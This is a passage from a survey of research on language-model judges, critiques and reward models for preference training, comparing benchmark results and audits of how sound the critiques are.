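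AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction-following that can correct for length, gives better evidence. Explanations raised win rates for policies built on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, although average answer length was within ten characters of plain DPO's. So brevity probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

The evidence on truthfulness is weaker. Gains on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were 0.8 and 1.6 points. Just and colleagues give no score for the policy before preference training, so the explanations may have made it more truthful or only limited a loss of truthfulness caused by DPO. An exact-match test can also mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong.

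To check that the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers shuffled them so that each pair had an explanation meant for another. A policy trained on the shuffled explanations won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the originals, and a policy trained on explanations with the opposite meaning won 10%. Content clearly affects the policy, but these contests mainly show how much harm bad explanations can do. The researchers did not compare either policy trained on altered explanations with one trained using plain DPO.

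Which model wrote the explanations made little difference. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini each wrote explanations for training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and every combination beat plain DPO. Policies did slightly better with explanations from their own starting model. These three models are too similar in ability to show what explanations from a much stronger model would add.

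The starting model mattered more. The table shows the range of win rates against plain DPO on Orca as γ varied from 1 to 10, for both brief, general explanations and detailed ones.

| Starting model | General explanations | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 (base) | 60–63% | 60–66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62% | 56–60% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58% | 48–51% |

Zephyr had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and detailed explanations gave it no benefit. Similarly, in the reward model experiments, critiques helped base models much more than they helped Command R. The gains may therefore not carry over to current models, which have had far more preference training than any of these.

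### Critiques and revisions in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critiques to produce better training answers. A chat model trained to be helpful responded to a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. It then criticised its response according to a written principle, such as avoiding dangerous or illegal advice, and revised it. The model had not been tuned to write critiques and had only a few worked examples in its prompt to guide it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision up to four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a new model on the revisions.

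The researchers also tested whether the critiques were necessary by having the model revise its responses without critiquing them first. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, scored both kinds of revision. Critiques clearly improved the revisions from small models. For large models, revisions made with critiques scored only slightly higher, and the researchers called the difference unnoticeable.

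The critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were usually less harmful than the original responses. A capable model could evidently fix a harmful answer without first describing what was wrong with it. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

The researchers didn't train a policy on the direct revisions, so this comparison scores the revisions themselves. It also covers only harmful content, where the fault is usually obvious. A critique might help a large model more when the fault is a subtle error in a proof.

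### Judges that reason before choosing

In the AI-feedback stage of Constitutional AI, a model labels pairs of answers for the reward model by choosing the less harmful one. Written reasoning can improve these choices, but the reward model never receives that reasoning, so any benefit to the policy has to come through better labels.

On 438 test comparisons, reasoning step by step made larger models significantly more accurate. Averaging over five pieces of reasoning gave a further small improvement.

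Reasoning also made the labels overconfident. The judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated when it answered directly, so a 70% preference was right about 70% of the time. When it reasoned first, the reasoning usually included a verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to 40–60%.

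This limit is strong under the Bradley-Terry formula, where a target of 99% corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6 and a target of 60% to a difference of 0.4. The limit also gives an obvious case and a fairly close one the same label, which discards the degrees of confidence that make a second opinion useful.

Crowdworkers found the policy trained on labels produced with reasoning slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained on labels produced without it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because different models produced the two sets of labels and only the labels produced with reasoning had their probabilities limited.

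Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a closer comparison at Google. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, which had instruction training but no reinforcement learning or training as a judge. In the version with reasoning, it explained which answer was better, then chose one with that explanation in its context. The table shows the percentage of its choices that agreed with human labels.

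| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instructions, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Reasoning added 1.2 to 1.4 points with short instructions but at most 0.6 with detailed ones. The detailed instructions for summaries defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, so they may have given the model some of what it would otherwise have worked out in its explanation. With 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

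Averaging over 16 sampled explanations made the judge worse, lowering its agreement on summaries from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produced poorer explanations than always choosing the most likely next word.

They then trained two summarising policies, one on labels from short instructions without reasoning and the other on labels from detailed instructions with reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. This is the most direct evidence here that a better prompt for an untuned judge can improve a policy. But the two sets of labels differed in both instructions and reasoning. Judging by the table, the detailed instructions account for 1.3 of the 1.9 points gained in agreement, so the reasoning may have contributed little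 to the better policy.

The reward model used to train the preferred policy was the less accurate one, agreeing with people on 74.2% of test pairs, compared with 77.9% for the other. A researcher who compared only pairwise accuracy would have chosen the labels that led to the worse policy. Each policy came from a single training run, though, so part of the difference between them may be due to chance.

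The reward model for summaries was 79.3% accurate when trained on human labels and 74.2% when trained on AI labels, yet evaluators liked the two resulting policies equally. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The explanations averaged 61 tokens and accounted for about an eighth of the cost of each AI label.

Prompted judges can also work without writing critiques, so an untuned judge's success is not evidence that critiques are useful. In another experiment, a small PaLM 2 model rated each of the policy's summaries from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating served directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred this policy to one whose reward model was trained on the same small model's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy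 still beat the starting one 66% of the time.

### Prompted judges in 2025 and 2026

In recent training methods, the judge often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Lambert describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. Like a critique, a rubric spells out what matters, but the judge applies the same rubric to every answer to a prompt.

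*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had no special training for the task and scored answers to 402 prompts against criteria written by experts, about seven per prompt. The judge can explain its verdict on each criterion, but only the scores served as rewards. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judging fees.

The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the policy, and the score measures the same thing as the reward. The run shows that developers can use an untuned judge cheaply. It doesn't show whether the judge's critiques help, because the researchers didn't test a version without written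 explanations.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) comes closer to testing the value of written feedback. Its method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of answers during training and derives new criteria from the differences, so the rubric can cover faults its human authors didn't foresee. On tests that included AlpacaEval and a set of difficult science questions, policies trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than those trained on human-written rubrics alone.

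Here the written criteria change the reward, and the baseline lacks them. The gain supports using untuned critics only to the extent that a model without special training can write such criteria. The gain could also come from the wording of the new criteria, from updating the reward as the policy changes, or both. A static rubric can become outdated, just like a reward model trained on the policy's early answers. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the same untuned model compare the same new answers in two runs, writing criteria in one and only choosing a winner in the other.

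## Untuned judges and trained reward models on shared benchmarks

A developer with an untuned critic can ask it which of two answers is better. If its verdicts are more accurate than a trained reward model's, using them directly may work better than training a reward model on its critiques.

### The 2024 scores

Yu and colleagues list RewardBench scores for both prompted judges and trained reward models.

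| Method | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) as judge | 86.0 |
| Plain reward model built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.4 |
| Best reward model of Ye and colleagues, with critiques from the same GPT-4 Turbo | 70.4 |
| The same method rerun on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 87.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts look far more useful than its critiques, but the comparison is uneven. The reward model was trained on only 5,000 pairs and used critiques that each covered a single answer, while GPT-4 Turbo as a judge compared both answers directly.

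Nearly all of the gap comes from Chat, where the judge scored 95.3% and the reward model 38.0%. Across the other three categories, the judge averaged 82.9% and the reward model 81.2%, with the reward model eight points ahead on Chat Hard. In the experiments on the 35B base model, doubling the number of training pairs fixed the low Chat score, so the small dataset probably explains more of the gap than the critiques do.

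A closer comparison is possible because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was both a prompted judge and the starting point for the plain reward model.

| Test | Llama as judge | Reward model built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrossEval, average | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| QA Feedback | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| SHP | 63.3 | 65.1 |

Preference training helped on two tests and hurt slightly on the other two, with no difference above 2.5 points. The judge had the advantage of seeing both answers. Even so, a developer in 2024 could get about the same accuracy by prompting a language model well as by training a reward model from it.

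### Harder benchmarks

RM-Bench and JudgeBench have become standard measures alongside RewardBench 2. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content regardless of style. In its Hard setting, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively correct.

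Trained reward models, both scalar and generative, have done well on these tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models with up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. NVIDIA's BR-RM, which Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Think Twice*, is a generative reward model that works in two turns. In the first, it selects a few criteria from a list of nine and lists possible problems. In the second, it re-evaluates the answers for those problems and chooses a winner.

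The table combines results from these two papers and from Malik and colleagues.

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Untuned judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Untuned judge | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Untuned judge | 76.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untuned judge | 79.5 | – | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | Untuned judge | – | – | 86.2 |
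| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar, 2024 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar, 2025 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Generative, 2025 | – | 85.9 | – |

The best small scalar model beat every untuned judge listed here on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, but o3-mini beat it on JudgeBench. The results by domain help to explain this. On RewardBench 2, they were:

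| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.5 | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 61.9 | 41.9 | 66.3 |
| Math | 89.8 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 89.5 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 80.5 | 86.2 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 81.1 | 83.7 | 81.2 |

Gemini led by 12 points in Math, where it could compute the answer. The scalar model led Gemini by 18 points in Focus and by about nine in both Factuality and Safety. The wrong answers in Focus respond to slightly altered versions of the prompt, and Safety follows a detailed policy on when to refuse. A reward model can learn such conventions from training data, but a judge's general prompt doesn't include them. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better result, which made the comparison fairer to the judges.

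On JudgeBench, o3-mini scored 74.8% at low reasoning effort, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. At high effort it judged every coding pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the scalar model. But on knowledge questions it scored 67.5%, nine points below the scalar model, and extra effort had raised that score by less than five points. This fits the theoretical distinction between computation and knowledge, since longer reasoning can help a judge trace a program but can't supply facts it never learned.

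Recent studies of newer judges mostly compare them with one another. *RankJudge* (2026) rates 21 judges on synthetic multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 Elo points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,867. Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh with 1,510, below Sonnet 4.6, so a model that writes excellent answers isn't necessarily an excellent judge. A judge's rank can evidently also depend on which model wrote the test. When Opus 4.7 generated the conversations, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh.

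Strong judges also disagree on individual verdicts. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to medical prompts against 454 criteria. Each pair agreed on 84% to 91% of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. If every criterion has a correct verdict, at least one judge was wrong on the other 18.5%, so the three judges' average error rate was at least 6%.

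### What the leaderboards leave open

Benchmark entries differ in training data and starting model as well as in type of reward model, so a higher score doesn't show that one type is better. With the same Skywork-Reward-V2 training data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and one built on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6%, a gap larger than many of those between scalar and generative models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their scores are not 16 independent results.

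Untuned judges also labeled much of the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, guided by similar examples that people had already labeled. In a test of one round of this process, filtering new pairs with the judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges human-labeled examples increased the gain from their filtering by 0.9 points.

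The experiment also tested written guidance. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When the same annotators also received model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, their labels improved it by 1.1 points. Critiques helped the human readers in Saunders and colleagues' experiments in a similar way. The evidence that the notes helped is weak, though, because the annotators labeled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment.

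Test questions can also leak into training data. Skywork-Reward-V2 draws on more than 40 public sources, while developers of closed models rarely disclose their training sources. Yu and colleagues removed prompts from two training datasets because the prompts resembled their test questions. RewardBench 2 reduces the risk by using mostly unpublished prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

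Scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.5% on RM-Bench in Liu and colleagues' table but 61.0% in Jiao and colleagues'. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other five domains for development, which leaves only 60 cases for precise instruction following. GPT-4o-mini scores 79% on the RewardBench 2 items covered in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), well above the 64.9% listed elsewhere for the larger GPT-4o. These two figures almost certainly come from different items or scoring rules.

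A high benchmark score may not lead to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with RLHF results.

### Writing and not writing with the same model

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by training one model to judge in two ways. After reading both answers, the model can either name the winner with its first word or write out its reasoning before choosing. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs. The table shows the 8B model's accuracy.

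| Benchmark | Task | Immediate verdict | After reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench | Safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| RM-Bench | Code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench | Math | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench | Math | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench | Coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
| JudgeBench | Reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |

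Writing critiques helped most with logic, code and mathematics. It did little for chat and safety on RM-Bench, but it raised Chat accuracy by six points on the original RewardBench. It didn't help with knowledge questions, where the 4B model's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.0%.

The same weights produced both kinds of verdict, so this is the clearest evidence here that written reasoning can improve a judge's verdicts. However, the final stage of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts only when they followed written reasoning, and some of the gain may come from this extra practice. The model was also trained as a judge, so an untuned model might gain more or less from writing out its reasoning.

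Other reward models built on Qwen3-8B show how far extra data can replace written reasoning. Wu and colleagues list JudgeBench scores of 72.4% for their model with reasoning and 73.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2, but only the Skywork score is an average of the four subject scores. The table below uses that average for both models, which puts Wu and colleagues' model ahead.

| Reward model on Qwen3-8B | Writes first? | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
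|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow, immediate verdict | No | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 66.9 |
| Fast-Slow, after reasoning | Yes | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 75.7 |
| BR-RM | Yes | Mix of four datasets | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.3 |

The scalar model was trained on 1,300 times as many pairs as the reasoning model. It did better on RewardBench but worse on the two harder tests. Written reasoning, like critiques, seems most valuable to developers with few labels.

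Writing more doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of BR-RM with one to four turns, and accuracy peaked at two. They suspect that with repeated checking, the model starts to flag errors that aren't there. In *RankJudge*, several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per verdict, while the top-ranked judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 1,723.

### The cost of writing, and when to skip it

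The 8B Fast-Slow model takes 0.12 seconds to give a verdict immediately and 27 seconds when it reasons first, about 230 times as long. The PPO run in *UltraFeedback* needed scores for about 41,000 answers. Judging each answer once, one after another, would take 80 minutes without reasoning and almost 13 days with it. Developers can run many judgments in parallel, and Jiao and colleagues argue that modern training systems can hide much of the delay, but developers still have to pay for the computation.

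In *RankJudge*, the open model Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1,695 and cost $0.0023 per verdict, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, 41,000 verdicts would cost about $94 with Gemma and more than $940 with Gemini.

A judge can also save time by reasoning only about difficult pairs. In the hybrid version of Fast-Slow, the model reasons only if it gives the two answers similar probabilities and puts some probability on words other than the two verdicts. The 8B model skipped reasoning in 39% of cases and was about as accurate as when it always reasoned. The average time per case fell from 21.2 to 11.9 seconds on RewardBench, but only from 32.1 to 29.0 seconds on JudgeBench, where few pairs are easy.

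Choosing when to reason could in principle also improve accuracy. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%. Wu and colleagues calculate that choosing perfectly between the immediate and reasoned verdicts would give 90.3% accuracy. That ceiling is probably far too high, since it counts lucky guesses. If the two verdicts were independent coin flips, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but there would be no basis for choosing between them.

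*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by sampling five short answers. If at least four agree, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, it generates several chains of reasoning, and a small trained scorer picks the best. On MATH, accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when the system always reasoned. The paper reports that the method cut time by 62% and computation by 49%, but its ablation table implies cuts of about a third for each. These savings were measured on mathematics problems, so they may not carry over to judging preference pairs.

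An untuned judge can also serve as a backup for a scalar reward model. Wu and colleagues include one such system, Uncertainty-Router-8B, in their comparison. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores the pairs on which its uncertainty is low, and the system sends some of the others to DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. At its best setting, the system scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench. The comparison doesn't include the small reward model on its own, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek-R1 added.

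## Audits of what untuned critics write

Benchmarks count how often a judge picks the right answer, but a judge can pick it for a bad reason. A reward model that reads critiques, or learns to write them, is exposed to the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. In early 2026, two groups at Alibaba checked for bad reasons by comparing models' reasons with the written explanations that annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset.

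### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. It counted a critique as flawed if its arguments differed too much from the annotators'. The share of flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

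These are shares of the correct verdicts, not of all verdicts. The paper's introduction refers to "correct preference predictions", and a later section uses the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict. Combining them with the accuracies that the paper lists for HelpSteer3 gives approximate shares of all pairs:

| Critic | Right verdict, sound critique | Right verdict, flawed critique | Wrong verdict |
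|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 27% | 20% |

In one of the paper's examples, an untuned model compares two answers to a question about the causes of the French Revolution. It writes that both are factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A reward model trained on this critique would learn to score answers higher for structure and not to penalize the errors.

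As in *Generative Verifiers*, flawed critiques can accompany so many right verdicts because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. If a critic guesses whenever it can't find the deciding reason, its lucky guesses will be about as common as its wrong verdicts. Gemini was wrong on 18% of pairs, so it should have guessed right on about another 18%. That is 22% of its right verdicts, close to the measured 26%. For Claude, the same calculation gives 24%, well below the measured 34%. The excess might come from surface features that happen to predict the winner, or from good reasons that the annotators didn't mention.

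A critic guessing among four answers, as in most of RewardBench 2, would be right only once for every three errors. Correct guesses are very rare when the answer is a number. Zongqi Wang and colleagues also had models solve competition problems from MATH-500 and found that invalid reasoning very rarely led to a correct answer.

Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are less rare on problems chosen because they tend to produce them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. Among the correct solutions to these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 contained flawed reasoning.

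Even on technical subjects, a model can justify a correct binary verdict with incorrect claims. In *Solver to System* (2026), models had to say whether code for scientific simulations was valid. An expert read ten justifications that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave when it correctly called code invalid, and found incorrect claims in four.

The 26% and 34% also depend on how the researchers defined a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the main arguments made by the critic and by the annotators, then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the critic's arguments that match the annotators' (precision) with the share of the annotators' arguments that the critic found (recall). If the annotators had identified a fatal error, only that error counted among their arguments. A critic that named the fatal error and two other important faults would have a precision of one third, a recall of 1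 and an F1 score of 0.5. When the researchers later used this measure as a training reward, a critique had to score above 0.5 to count as sound. If the audit used the same threshold, this critique would have counted as flawed.

Gemini also graded its own critiques in this audit, which makes its lead over Claude less certain.

### Can models recognise a good critique?

Comparing critiques with human reasons requires people to write the reasons first. A method that takes less work is to use a meta-judge, a model that reads the answers and the critique and classifies the critique as sound or unsound. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested this method on 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. The 95% ranges below reflect only sampling error.

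| Model | Accuracy as meta-judge | 95% range | Accuracy when comparing with the annotators' main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 60–84% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 36–63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 16–40% | 73% |

The ranges are wide, but each model did much better when it had human reasons to compare with. Gemini's correct decisions rose from 36 to 45.

GPT-4o mini's 27% is too far below 50% to be explained by guessing. It may have approved nearly everything. It was prompted to judge whether the critique was accurate, but not whether it had found the main fault, so it could reasonably approve a true but trivial remark. The researchers don't report how many of the 49 critiques they considered sound. If it was about a quarter, approving every critique would score about 27% and rejecting every one would score about 73%, the same as Gemini. Without that number, Gemini's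 score is weak evidence that it can tell good critiques from bad ones.

The wording of a question can greatly affect how well a model judges explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation was valid if changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time (counting ties as half, with chance at 50%). Asked whether changing the named facts would work, one of the models reached 96%. A meta-judge may therefore do better with a precise question, such as whether line 4 divides by zero, than with a general one about accuracy.

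These results are relevant to Critic-RM's ranking version, in which a model rates its own critiques and keeps the two it rates highest. Ranking is easier than the test with 49 critiques, because a model that rates everything too highly can still put the better critiques first. The correlation between a model's ratings and people's is a better test of ranking, since general leniency doesn't affect it.

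*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely models' ratings of critiques correlate with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Without human-written reference critiques, GPT-4 Turbo scored 47 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 16. With reference critiques, GPT-4 Turbo scored 66, while human raters averaged 79. So a strong model of 2024 could rank critiques moderately well, but a weak one barely could. Even with reference critiques, the average model scored 23 on mathematics and code but only 3 on tasks such as chat, summarising and translation. A model that ranks its own critiques is therefore likely to remove more bad critiques of proofs and programs than of essays.

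Critic-RM has a model rank its own critiques of the same answer, which neither study tested. A model may also miss a mistake in its critique for the same reason it made the mistake.

### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) break the annotators' explanations into separate reasons and count how many a model recovers. Their benchmark has 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, split evenly among code, science and technology, general chat, and languages other than English.

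For each pair, GPT-5 turned three annotators' comments into a checklist of specific faults. It merged duplicates and dropped praise, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven faults, and the average was 4.4.

The model under test then lists its five most important reasons and names a winner. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compares the two lists and gives each possible match a score *s* from 0 to 1. A reason that only says one answer is "better" or "illogical", without locating the problem, gets 0. Each reason can be matched only once, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several faults. If *R*<sub>h</sub> is the human checklist for a pair and π is a set of one-to-one matches, the score for that pair is

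$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is the average of this score over all pairs.

In one example of what the measure can reveal, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second answer, as the annotators had, but for very different reasons.

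| Annotators' reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer never names the product | Found | Missed |
| The first answer uses hashtags | Missed | Missed |
| The first answer exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| The second answer omits the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

o3-mini praised the second answer's emojis and its clearly labeled options. It also gave that answer credit for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either answer. A reward model that learned from this critique could be fooled by any answer that claims to follow the instructions.

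Across the whole benchmark, the two models chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure, so on a typical pair it recovered fewer than two of the roughly four reasons. The 19 included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models when the paper appeared in February 2026. Neither Alibaba audit covers the much stronger models released since.

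### Do annotators agree on their reasons?

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. A critic can lose points because its reasons are wrong or because it noticed different faults than the annotators did. If each annotator noticed a random half of the faults in a pair of answers, a fourth annotator would find only half of the faults listed by the first three. The best model's 0.4 would look quite good compared with that human score of 0.5.

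Binghai Wang and colleagues don't report a human score, although they could estimate one by comparing each annotator's reasons with those of the other two. They also tested models on creative writing. Three new annotators judged 350 pairs, and the researchers kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. People's reasons are probably most alike on those pairs.

One of their examples shows how much annotators' reasons can differ. A user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The losing answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized". Two of the three annotators objected that nothing supports this, and one of them also found the answer's discussion of metaphors irrelevant. The third complained that the answer didn't point out the user's mistake about the name.

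The same example shows how a checklist can leave out a valid point. Thatcher's cabinet included Douglas Hurd, and an annotator mentioned the correct first name, but GPT-5 dropped this remark from the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later took the test itself, it criticised the losing answer for turning to Howe and leaving out Douglas Hurd. This reasonable objection earned no credit, but GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered the whole list.

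Other studies confirm that people can agree on a verdict without sharing reasons, and can see the same features but weigh them differently:

- *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare pieces of writing. They often disagreed because they valued different qualities, such as clarity or emotional immediacy, and not because some had overlooked a feature. On the clearest pairs, all seven chose the same text.
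- *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) found that annotators who chose the same label could explain it quite differently, though the study had only a few annotators.
- *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found individual habits in the kinds of explanation people gave when judging whether one sentence follows from another.
- *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked people who compared answers to choose a main reason, such as accuracy or concision. The link between their choice of reason and their agreement on the winner fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

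None of these results shows what share of one annotator's reasons another annotator would also give, so the true human score on rationale consistency could be close to 0.4 or far above it.

Another weakness of rationale consistency is that it measures only recall. A critic that finds three of four faults and adds two false accusations scores 75%, the same as one that finds three and adds two valid points. The limit of five reasons restricts how much a critic can gain by guessing, but false claims carry no penalty. The F1 score of Zongqi Wang and colleagues instead penalises every important argument that the annotators didn't make, including true ones. Neither measure checks the extra claims against the answers.

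Binghai Wang and colleagues found that their scores hardly changed when they replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the model that matches reasons, and that models ranked similarly on HelpSteer3 and on creative writing. But both matching models used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't show that the checklists covered every fault. The measure is better suited to comparing models, such as o3 and o3-mini, than to estimating how much of a critique is wrong.

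*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an audit that doesn't require reasons from humans. A separate model reads each critique and decides whether it supports the verdict that follows. This can catch a critic whose critique contradicts its verdict, but o3-mini's remarks about emojis would probably pass because they support its choice.

### Length and style

Binghai Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons that a Qwen3 model with no extra training as a judge gave for its judgments. Most cited specific evidence in the answers, but about 18% praised one answer without comparing it with the other. A reward model can learn little from praise that applies equally to both answers.

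Verdicts can still depend on length and polish. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal qualifying exam, and human examiners and another model graded their answers. The model grader consistently overvalued style and wordiness, and it sometimes rated answers with fatal legal errors as nearly good enough to pass. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. A critic with this bias would pass it on to the reward model, which critiques are supposed to help avoid such shortcuts.

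### Favoring its own answers

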